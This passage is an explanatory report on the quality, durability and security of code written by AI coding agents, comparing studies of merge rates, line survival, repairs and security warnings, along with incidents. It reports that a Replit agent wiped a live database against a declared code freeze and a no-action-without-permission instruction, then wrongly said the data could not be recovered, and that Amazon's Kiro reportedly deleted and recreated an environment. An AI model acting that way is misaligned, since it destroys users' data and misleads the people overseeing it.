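Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the human ones had a single commit, which Watanabe and colleagues treat as needing no revision. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. The same number of merged pull requests in each group, 214, had further commits before the merge, so Claude Code's single-commit share is lower only because projects turned down more of its pull requests.

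Rejections often had little to do with code quality. Maintainers closed 92 Claude Code pull requests and gave no reason for 59 of them. In 11 cases the project had chosen another solution, and five pull requests existed only to run automated checks. A few were plainly bad. One reviewer complained that the code "is badly extracted and has some hallucinations" and that it broke the user interface.

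Later papers sometimes describe these results more harshly. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) says that nearly half of the merged pull requests went in "only after human revision". In the original study, 45.1% had more than one commit, and in 41.1% of those, Claude co-authored some of the later commits. The extra commits could also come from an author who hadn't finished. By the same measure, 41.5% of the merged human pull requests needed revision.

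Commits made after submission fixed bugs in 47.7% of the revised Claude Code pull requests, updated documentation in 29.0%, restructured code in 27.1% and tidied its style in 23.4% (many did more than one of these). In the median case, these commits changed almost as many lines as the original submission had, and the figure was slightly higher for human pull requests.

Some of the bugs wouldn't show up in a quick trial. In one case, Claude had written code that only gave a warning when it failed to read or write a file, and then carried on. A later commit made the program stop instead, because it could otherwise have continued with corrupted data. Watanabe and colleagues frequently found this kind of lax error handling in the code they examined.

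Code that appears in a single commit may still have been revised, since a developer may have spent an hour correcting Claude's work before committing it. Claude Code was also only two months old when the study's data ended. But the rise in requested changes at the firms Chen and Stratton studied suggests that developers have continued to revise code before merging it.

### How researchers follow a line of code

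*Merged, Not Measured* cites research on 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that acceptance is a poor guide to the quality of the code afterwards. Researchers have to follow the code itself to find out what happens to it after it is merged.

The fear that AI-written code doesn't last comes largely from GitClear, a company that analyses code repositories. GitClear examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that churn, the share of lines reverted or updated less than two weeks after they were written, was rising as AI assistants spread. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) turned this into the "disposable code hypothesis", that projects merge agents' code quickly and soon change or delete it. GitClear's figures can't test the hypothesis because they combine human and AI code.

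To test this, researchers record every line that a merged pull request added, then search later commits for the first one that changes or deletes each line. Git, the version-control software that GitHub is built on, makes this possible with `git blame`, a command that lists the last commit to change each line of a file.

Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends, so researchers record only that each lasted at least until then. Dropping these lines would make code look more short-lived than it is, and treating them as permanent would make it look too durable. Recording them this way also lets researchers compare a line they followed for a year with one they followed for two months.

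The usual measure is the hazard ratio. Among lines that haven't changed yet, it is the share of agents' lines that change on a given day divided by the share of human lines that do. A ratio above 1 means agents' lines change sooner, and a ratio below 1 means they change later. Most of these studies compare agents' lines only with human lines in the same project, because some projects rewrite their code constantly and others hardly touch it.

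If the ratio stays the same over time, it converts into a share of lines:

share of agents' lines changed = 1 − (1 − share of human lines changed)^(hazard ratio)

If developers correct 10% of human-written lines within 90 days and the hazard ratio for corrections is 1.49, they correct 1 − 0.9^1.49, or about 14.5%, of agent-written lines in the same period. This is slightly less than 10% × 1.49 = 14.9% because each line counts only once, so the pool of uncorrected lines shrinks faster for agents.

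### Evidence that agents' code needs more repairs

The strongest evidence against agents' code is about corrective maintenance, or changes that fix faults. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code from May 2025 to May 2026 in 182 open-source projects that had used agents for at least three months. They compared code within each project.

Counting every kind of change, agents' lines had a hazard ratio of 1.11 relative to human lines (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so the data are consistent with no difference. In the raw totals, 75.8% of agents' lines were still unchanged at the end, compared with 65.6% of human lines. The two results differ mostly because agents' lines were newer on average and had had less time to change, which the hazard ratio allows for.

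For corrective maintenance alone, the hazard ratio was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. The paper's introduction gives a 46% higher rate, which matches the ratio of 1.46 from a second model. The two models differ in how they treat a line replaced for another reason, such as a new feature. The first stops counting the line at that point, so it measures how often repairs reach lines that nobody has changed yet. The second keeps counting it as a line that will never need a repair, so its ratio reflects the share of all lines that end up repaired.

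Within 180 days of a merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by humans. The agents' rate was nearly 50% higher, but the difference was only 13 lines per 1,000. A single faulty line can still be enough to charge customers twice.

Xia and Miller also looked at why agents' code fared worse in some projects than in others. They calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects, again counting all changes, and called it the project's "agentic maintenance burden". Of the six project characteristics they tested, only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant link to the burden. The burden was about 6% higher for each 10-percentage-point rise in that share. By this estimate, it would be about 25% higher in a project that merges 60% of its pull requests without review than in one that merges 20% without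 review.

This fits the argument that review catches problems early, but the evidence is fairly weak. The interval only just excludes no effect, and the six characteristics together explain only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also give their agents vaguer instructions or have fewer people who know the code, which could affect the result.

Xia and Miller found a similar pattern over time. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a repair were about 8% higher. That would raise repairs from 20% of commits to about 21.3%, for example. The odds rose about as much for human commits alone, so people were making some of the extra repairs.

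### Studies that reach other answers

Rahman and colleagues found no sign of disposable code. They looked at 2,794 merged pull requests from before August 2025, across 215 open-source projects, and followed the added lines to the end of that year. They excluded outside libraries and files that tools generate.

Lines written by agents were changed later than lines written by humans, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 and an interval from 0.75 to 0.93. In the first two weeks, the period GitClear used for churn, both were changed at almost the same rate, with a ratio of 1.01. The 0.83 figure weights every pull request equally, however many lines it added. Weighting every line equally gives a ratio of 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so there may be no difference. Both weightings are reasonable, but the first describes a typical pull request and the second a typical line, which makes the second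 depend heavily on a few enormous pull requests.

The paper exists in more than one version. Xia and Miller cite a version with two authors and a slightly different title, so numbers quoted from the paper elsewhere may not match the figures here.

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*. They took the first commit containing code from each of a sample of merged pull requests and checked it three days, one week and three weeks later. The sample had 1,560 commits by humans and 1,560 by each of five agents. At every check, a larger share of the human commits still had all their added lines. The differences were statistically clear but small.

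When every line must survive for a commit to count as surviving, large commits are less likely to pass. Suppose each line has a 1% chance of changing within three weeks, whoever wrote it. A commit of 60 lines then has about a 55% chance of surviving intact (0.99⁶⁰), and one of 376 lines has about a 2% chance. Those are roughly the median sizes of the human and Claude Code pull requests in Popescu and colleagues' data, counting both added and removed lines. Real lines don't change independently, so the true effect of size is much smaller, but in the same direction. The comparison also starts from the pull request's first commit, so it can include corrections that people made during review.

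Measuring churn per line can have the opposite effect. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarises work by Kraishan, who looked at the file each pull request had changed most. He counted the later commits to that file within 90 days and divided by the number of lines in the pull request. By this measure, Claude Code had the lowest churn of all, Copilot and Cursor had less than humans, and Codex and Devin had about as much as humans. But Claude Code stood out for high churn in Popescu and colleagues' data. Its large pull requests may explain some of the disagreement, since dividing by more lines gives a lower figure.

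### The same code analysed 88 ways

By autumn 2026, studies disagreed on whether agents' code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long. They had used different projects and methods, so it was unclear which caused the disagreement. In November, Rahman and colleagues went back to the 854,139 lines of their earlier study, this time including the outside and generated code, and compared agents' code with human code in 88 ways. They varied how they tracked each line, which files they included, how they weighted the code, what they counted as a change, and whether they compared code within projects or across them.

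Half the analyses covered Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks. The other half covered Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Rahman and colleagues call these four "human-supervised" because a developer usually directs them more closely, although the records don't show how closely developers directed them. Code from these four agents changed later than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses that covered them and sooner in one. The other 19 showed no clear difference.

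That exception relied on tracking lines by their position in the file. If someone inserts a line at the top, every line below it moves down, and this method may report them all as changed. In a manual check of 300 lines, only 36% of the changes it reported were real. The best method, which recognises a line after it moves, was right 99% of the time.

The result for the supervised agents is also unlikely to be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues shuffled the pull requests' authorship labels 500 times and repeated the analyses, and the shuffled data rarely produced as many results in the agents' favour. But the result depends mainly on Copilot. Compared with human lines in the same projects, Copilot's had a hazard ratio of 0.65, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.95. For the other three agents, the data were consistent with no difference. Claude Code contributed only 31 pull requests, too few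 to say much about a tool that so many professionals use.

For Devin, the answer depends on how researchers count. The table shows its hazard ratio under five counting choices. All five compare across projects and use the best method of tracking lines.

| What counts | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every line equally | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Every pull request equally | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
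| Every block of consecutive lines equally | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Every line, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Every line, but only in pull requests at least eight months old | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |

A single pull request causes much of this variation. It added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, or 42% of all Devin's lines in the study, and later commits changed fewer than 5% of the lines it added. When every line counts equally, this pull request makes Devin's code look durable. It has much less influence when every pull request or block counts equally, and it is not included in the last two rows.

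How a study calculates its uncertainty matters even more. One commit can reformat thousands of lines at once, so those lines aren't separate pieces of evidence. Treating them as separate made the intervals for Devin about 50 times too narrow. With that method, Devin's code appeared to change sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 analyses that compared them across projects. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for lines in the same project changing together, the number fell to three, and shuffling the labels would often produce at least that many.

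Within the same projects, none of the 22 analyses found a difference between Devin's code and human code. But only 31 projects contained both, so the study could reliably have detected a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third of the human rate or more than three times it.

Human code can also look bad by accident, because many repositories include generated files, and rebuilding one can change every line in it. Human pull requests had added 96% of the lines that the team's earlier study classed as outside or generated code, mostly in one large file. With that code included, later commits changed 46.5% of human lines. Without it, they changed 25.0%, compared with 21.5% of Devin's lines and 20.1% of the supervised agents'. These are the best available figures for how much code changes in the 5 to 12 months after a merge, but they are simple totals that don't adjust for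 differences in age or project.

### What counts as a repair

Researchers can count more or fewer repairs to agents' code in the same project history, depending on how they label the commits. Xia and Miller labeled commits partly by keywords in the commit messages and used an LLM for unclear cases. Rahman and colleagues tested both approaches on 5,303 commits and compared the labels for 618 of them with a person's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their keyword rules scored 0.38 and the LLMs about 0.7. Two people who labeled the same commits scored 0.68 with each other.

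The keyword rules counted one commit as a repair because its message begins with "fix:", but it only reformatted 128 lines that Devin had written so that they would pass an automated style check. Two of the three LLMs labelled it as an improvement to working code. Such errors matter for comparisons with human code if agents and people write different kinds of commit messages. The keyword rules classed agents' changes to agents' code as repairs more often than people's changes, while the LLMs did so less often.

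After correcting for the LLMs' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about 24% of the commits that changed code were repairs, whether the code came from supervised agents, Devin or people. They also tried to reproduce Xia and Miller's result on their own data. The hazard ratio for repairs was 0.68 when they relied on keywords first and 1.37 when they used LLM labels, but neither differed clearly from 1.

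This weakens Xia and Miller's finding but doesn't refute it. Their labels agreed with a person's at 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits, far better than Rahman and colleagues' keyword rules did. The ratio of 1.37 is also not far from 1.49, and Xia and Miller's data cover a later period, when agents did more work. A higher rate of repairs is therefore still plausible, but other researchers haven't yet confirmed it with reliable labels.

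### Who makes the later changes

Companies hope that agents will maintain the code they write, but Rahman and colleagues describe two studies that seem to conflict on how often this happens. Sawada and colleagues found that people did about 83% of the maintenance on files that agents had created. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' pull requests were more likely than human ones to need a fix within 30 days, and that the same agent made 69.6% of those fixes.

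In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code. Across all the team's measures, the highest share for agents was 29.9%, among pull requests that changed Devin's code within a week. When an agent made the change, it was nearly always the one that had written the code. For example, Devin opened all 71 of the agent pull requests that changed its code in the first 30 days.

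Takerngsaksiri and colleagues may still be right, because they counted only confirmed fixes, while Rahman and colleagues counted every kind of change. Agents might make many quick repairs while people do most of the later work, such as adding features and adapting the code to new requirements.

Some early changes continue the original work rather than maintain it. Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within about three days of the merge, and 14 of 20 sampled changes continued the original task or moved on to the next in a series. Copilot typically returned to its own code after six weeks, and only 6 of 20 similarly sampled changes continued the original work. A tool that delivers a feature in three pull requests will therefore have more early revision than a tool that delivers it in one large pull request, even if the final code is identical.

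The 87.7% also overstates how much of this work people do by hand, because it classifies each commit by the name on it. A fix that Claude Code writes counts as human work if a developer commits it under her own name. The figure falls to 83.7% if commits that credit an agent as co-author count as agent work, but many agents leave no such credit. Xia and Miller, who counted lines of code instead of commits and recognised co-author credits, found that agents' commits made nearly half of the changes to agents' code. People still made more than half of the bug fixes to that code, so a team that adopts agents should set aside people's time to maintain it.

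### What an unchanged line can mean

All the studies that follow code after a merge cover public projects and agents that leave a trace, such as a credit line. Developers who switch off the credit line may use agents differently, and some of their code is counted as human, which makes AI and human code look more alike. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 supposedly human pull requests and found signs in about 5.5% that an AI had written the code or the description, but they could not detect AI use that left no sign. Companies may also revise code more or less than volunteers do, since they can assign someone to maintain it.

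The results are also inevitably out of date, because a study that follows code for six months can't report on a model until at least six months after its release. Most of the agents' code in these studies came from 2025 models. Only Xia and Miller include data from 2026, and they don't report newer models separately. Nobody yet knows how well code from late-2026 models will last.

Average revision rates are a poor guide to any one project. In a project called weave, later commits changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans. In another, mini-qr, later commits changed 73% of the agents' lines and about 1% of the human-written lines, but the agents had added only 30 lines there. To assess its own AI-written code, a company should compare it with human-written code in the same project, using the same method for both.

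Even a perfect count of changes would be a poor measure of quality. People often change good code because users want more from it, and bad code can stay unchanged because nobody has read it or uses it, or because everyone is afraid to change it. The payment function that charges a customer twice when a reply is lost could run unchanged for a year, and every study described here would count its lines as having survived.

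## Security flaws and failures in AI-written software

Revision rates are weak evidence about security. In laboratory tests on tasks where insecure code is possible, AI models write it nearly half the time if nobody mentions security. Studies of public projects conflict on whether agents' code is less secure than people's. The best-documented failures involve databases without access rules and agents with permission to do far more than their task required.

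### Veracode's tests

The best-known tests come from Veracode, a company that sells security testing. It gives AI models 80 coding tasks, each with a secure and an insecure solution. In 2025, models chose the secure solution 55% of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average of 56% across four rounds of testing and more than 100 models. Nearly all the code compiled, so the insecure versions usually looked as finished as the secure ones.

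Veracode tested AI on coding tasks that invite a known security mistake. Much ordinary code, such as a function that sorts a list of names, offers no chance to make one. The tests therefore don't support the claim in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) that AI leaves a security hole in nearly half of its code.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* covers four programming languages and four kinds of flaw, and pass rates differ greatly between the flaws.

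| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break encryption that uses an outdated method | 87% |
| SQL injection | Type text that the program runs as a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Post text that other visitors' browsers run as code | 15% |
| Log injection | Enter text that adds false lines to the program's records | 12% |

Because the results vary so much between flaws, the average depends on how many tasks Veracode sets for each one. If each flaw had the same number of tasks, the average would be 49%. If three quarters of the tasks were about cryptography and SQL injection, the same models would average about 67%.

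SQL injection has a standard fix that works nearly everywhere, so a model can learn it as a pattern. Cross-site scripting is harder to prevent because the right fix depends on which text came from an untrusted source and where the page will display it. A model given only one function may not have that information.

The newest models in the tests were not clearly better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models in the summer 2026 round, at 68%, but six scored between 50% and 53%. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 56%, and the others 51%. Size and specialised training in coding made almost no difference. The results don't include models released after July 2026.

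The individual scores are better evidence than the flat average, because the 56% may pool every model since the tests began, in which case a new round would barely change it. For example, if 100 earlier models had averaged 55% and all 11 new ones had scored 68%, the overall average would still have been only about 56%.

The tests also leave out most of what a careful team would do. Veracode gives the models no security instructions, nobody reviews the code, and the models can't run a security scanner and fix what it flags, as an agent could. The results are therefore closest to what a beginner gets by accepting a chatbot's first answer. They are a poor estimate of what Cloudflare's engineers would merge after checking Claude's code line by line, although those engineers also missed a vulnerability.

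Veracode recommends its own products as part of the remedy, so it benefits from alarming results. The tests also compare models only with one another, so it is unclear whether programmers would do any better on the same tasks.

### Security findings in public projects

In real projects, AI-written code has gone through whatever tests and review the project uses, and researchers can compare it with human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found suspicious patterns less often in agents' pull requests than in human ones. But Xia and Miller's study of repairs, which also covered security, found more problems in agents' code than in human code.

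| | Kraishan | Xia and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2024–July 2025 | May 2025–May 2026 |
| What counts as a finding | Text patterns for eight kinds of weakness | Warnings from a code scanner, and known vulnerabilities in outside packages |
| Measure | Share of pull requests with at least one finding | Findings per changed line |
| Result | 2.9% for agents, 4.6% for people | Agents' rate was 1.14 times the human rate for code and 1.10 times for packages |

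Kraishan reports the difference as an odds ratio of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.85). This means the odds of a suspicious pattern, which are the share of pull requests with one divided by the share without, were 37% lower for agents.

Both results can be right. Suppose agents and people each submit 100 pull requests of the same length. If three of the agents' pull requests contain four flaws each, and five of the human ones contain one each, the agents have fewer flawed pull requests but more flaws in total (12 against five).

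The two studies also looked for different things. Much of the difference in Kraishan's data comes from passwords and keys written directly into the code, which appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Kraishan searched for text patterns, which is a crude method. An early version of one pattern matched ordinary import lines and inflated its count about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

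Codex supplied 59% of the agents' pull requests in this comparison, so the pooled result mostly describes Codex. Claude Code did much worse, with a suspicious pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests, about twice the human rate. But its pull requests were far longer, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people, and a longer change is more likely to contain at least one flaw. Per line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

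Xia and Miller ran the scanner Semgrep on the changed files before and after each commit and counted the new warnings. Agents introduced severe warnings at 1.51 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.70), a wider gap than for warnings overall. They also introduced slightly more packages with known vulnerabilities than humans did, perhaps because models suggest versions that were current when their training data ended.

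A warning does not confirm a vulnerability. Xia and Miller also measured how soon developers changed lines to fix a security problem. The hazard ratio for agents' code compared with human code was 1.20, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.75. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so agents' code may not have needed more security fixes. Many of the warnings could have been harmless, or developers might not have found the vulnerabilities yet.

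Xia and Miller's result probably deserves more weight because their data are newer and their tools look for more flaws. But both methods work best on code that is visibly wrong and are much less likely to detect a missing check.

### Apps with open databases

Missing access checks caused the best-known data exposures in vibe-coded apps. Many of these apps store their data with Supabase, a database hosting service, and the page in a visitor's browser contacts the database directly, using a key that anyone can read in the page's code. This is safe if the database has rules, known as row-level security, that let each visitor see only the rows meant for them. Without these rules, anyone can use the key to access all the data.

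Lovable is a service that builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language. In March 2025, Matt Palmer was looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how he edited a request the page sent so that it asked for the whole table of users, and got about 500 email addresses. He and a colleague, Kody Low, then ran a script that tried the same thing on 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase. It worked on 170 of them, or 10.3%. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services.

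Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, but an engineer at Palantir independently found the same problem that April and extracted information about people's debts and their home addresses. The 10.3% is only a rough guide to Lovable apps in general. The script tried only home pages and never logged in, so it probably missed some open databases, and projects in a showcase may not be typical.

Lovable added a security scanner in April. According to Palmer, it checked whether a database had any access rule but not whether the rule worked. In May he sent Linkable a request without the part that identifies the user and, without paying, added a record marked as paid.

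The vulnerability's entry in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws, notes that Lovable disputes it. Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-48757*, 2025). That is a weak defence for a product aimed at people who can't program, because many of them won't know that the rules exist. A Lovable employee also maintained Linkable.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the same fault. Its founder had announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site like ordinary users and within minutes found the public key and a database without row-level security. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could have read 1.5 million tokens that gave control of agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some containing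 keys to OpenAI's service. They could also have rewritten the posts. Moltbook closed the holes in just under three hours, but it took four rounds of fixes because the first left posts editable and several tables open. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded apps.

Both cases lacked working access rules, which software-building tools could turn on by default. A simple test that requested another user's data without logging in could have revealed the problem, though ordinary use wouldn't have.

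Reading the app's code might not have helped either. Wiz traced Moltbook's exposure to a single database setting, so a reviewer would have had to know that the setting mattered and check it. For this kind of fault, a good automatic check may be more reliable than a person reading every line.

### An agent that deleted a live database

An agent can also do serious damage without writing faulty code. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had told the agent to do nothing without permission. But the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored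 it with Replit's rollback feature.

The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and no technical barrier stood between the agent and the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

Bad code and excessive permissions need different remedies. A review before the merge can catch a faulty payment function, but it can't stop a command that an agent runs directly. As an invented example, if an agent runs 1,000 commands a day and one in 100,000 would destroy data, an agent with access to the live database will wipe data about once every 100 days. The team would lose only a few minutes to the same mistake if the agent could reach only a copy of the database.

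### The disputed Amazon outages

Press reports have linked two sets of outages at Amazon to AI tools, and Amazon disputes both accounts. The first set involved Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes without oversight, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The main outage, in December 2025, lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

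Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a role set up with the wrong permissions, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. The company said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS costs, in one of 39 regions. It called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December outage are partly compatible. An agent can delete a live system only if its permissions allow it, so the outage may have required both Kiro's decision and the misconfigured role. Amazon's reply doesn't describe what Kiro did, but the company introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which is a sensible remedy for excessive permissions whether a person or an agent is using them.

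The second set of outages hit Amazon's website and shopping app in March 2026. Some customers couldn't check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon had called a mandatory meeting about a "trend of incidents" over several months. Internal documents linked the incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors.

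Amazon responded that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the outage to the engineer's error and to its own systems, which let the error spread further than it should have. It also points out that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

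Outsiders can't settle the dispute. The press reports rely on unnamed employees and internal documents, and Amazon has a stake in the matter because it sells Kiro and, according to Engadget, had set a target of 80% weekly use. Even by Amazon's account, bad advice from an AI tool contributed to one outage. But there is no public proof that AI-written code caused any of the outages.

### What incidents can prove

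Reported incidents show how AI-written software can fail, but not whether it fails more often than other software, because nobody has counted the vibe-coded apps that run safely. Suppose 1% of 100,000 vibe-coded apps leaked data, and 2% of 20,000 hand-written ones did. That would be 1,000 leaks from vibe-coded apps and 400 from hand-written ones, even though each vibe-coded app was half as likely to leak.

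Palmer's scan is unusual in reporting how many projects it covered (1,645), but it has no comparison group of similar hand-written apps. Human-written software fails in the same ways. In Kraishan's data, people left passwords and keys in code more often than agents did. In October 2025, two months before the disputed outage, AWS had a much more serious one that disrupted services including Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo for 15 hours. Engadget notes that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

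Surveys about outages are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covered a report suggesting that four in five organisations had experienced outages as a result of AI code. But if AI writes half of a company's changes, and those changes are as risky as human ones, they will cause about half of the change-related outages. Most large companies will therefore have such an outage sooner or later. A more useful survey would compare the number of outages per change for AI-written and human-written code.

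The incidents are much better evidence about safeguards than about how common such failures are. Moltbook shows that a person can launch a popular service without access rules and not notice, and Replit's case shows that an instruction in a chat does not reliably restrict what an AI tool does.

### How often teams check AI-written code

In the survey that produced its 42% estimate of AI's share of code, Sonar (2026) found that 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing. The share of AI-written code that goes unchecked could still be less than half, because some of the other developers may skip checks only on trivial changes, and a colleague may review the code before it is merged.

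Checks before the merge seem to be more common. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). However, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests. The last group's approach is close to vibe coding as Karpathy first described it, even if their companies record the code as reviewed.

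Some of the checking is also less independent than it sounds. In the same survey, 47% of respondents worked at organisations that relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written. About three quarters always or usually had a person verify what an AI review tool flagged. Checking those flags catches false alarms, but not flaws the tool missed.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the LeadDev survey. Both it and Sonar benefit when customers worry about unchecked code. Sonar also reports that users of its main product are 44% less likely to have outages from AI-generated code, but companies that pay for such a product may well be more careful in other ways.

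Many companies lack the records to tell whether unchecked code is hurting them. In a LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, and 24% said theirs tracked no review metrics. LeadDev's earlier article *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) reported that 35% of teams wouldn't ship AI-generated code because they couldn't assess the risk.

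Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that the company ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review. He would send any change to payments, access rules or database structure to an engineer responsible for that area, regardless of who wrote it. Under that policy, someone who understood access rules would have looked at Moltbook's database before launch. But a person who vibe codes an app alone often has no such engineer.
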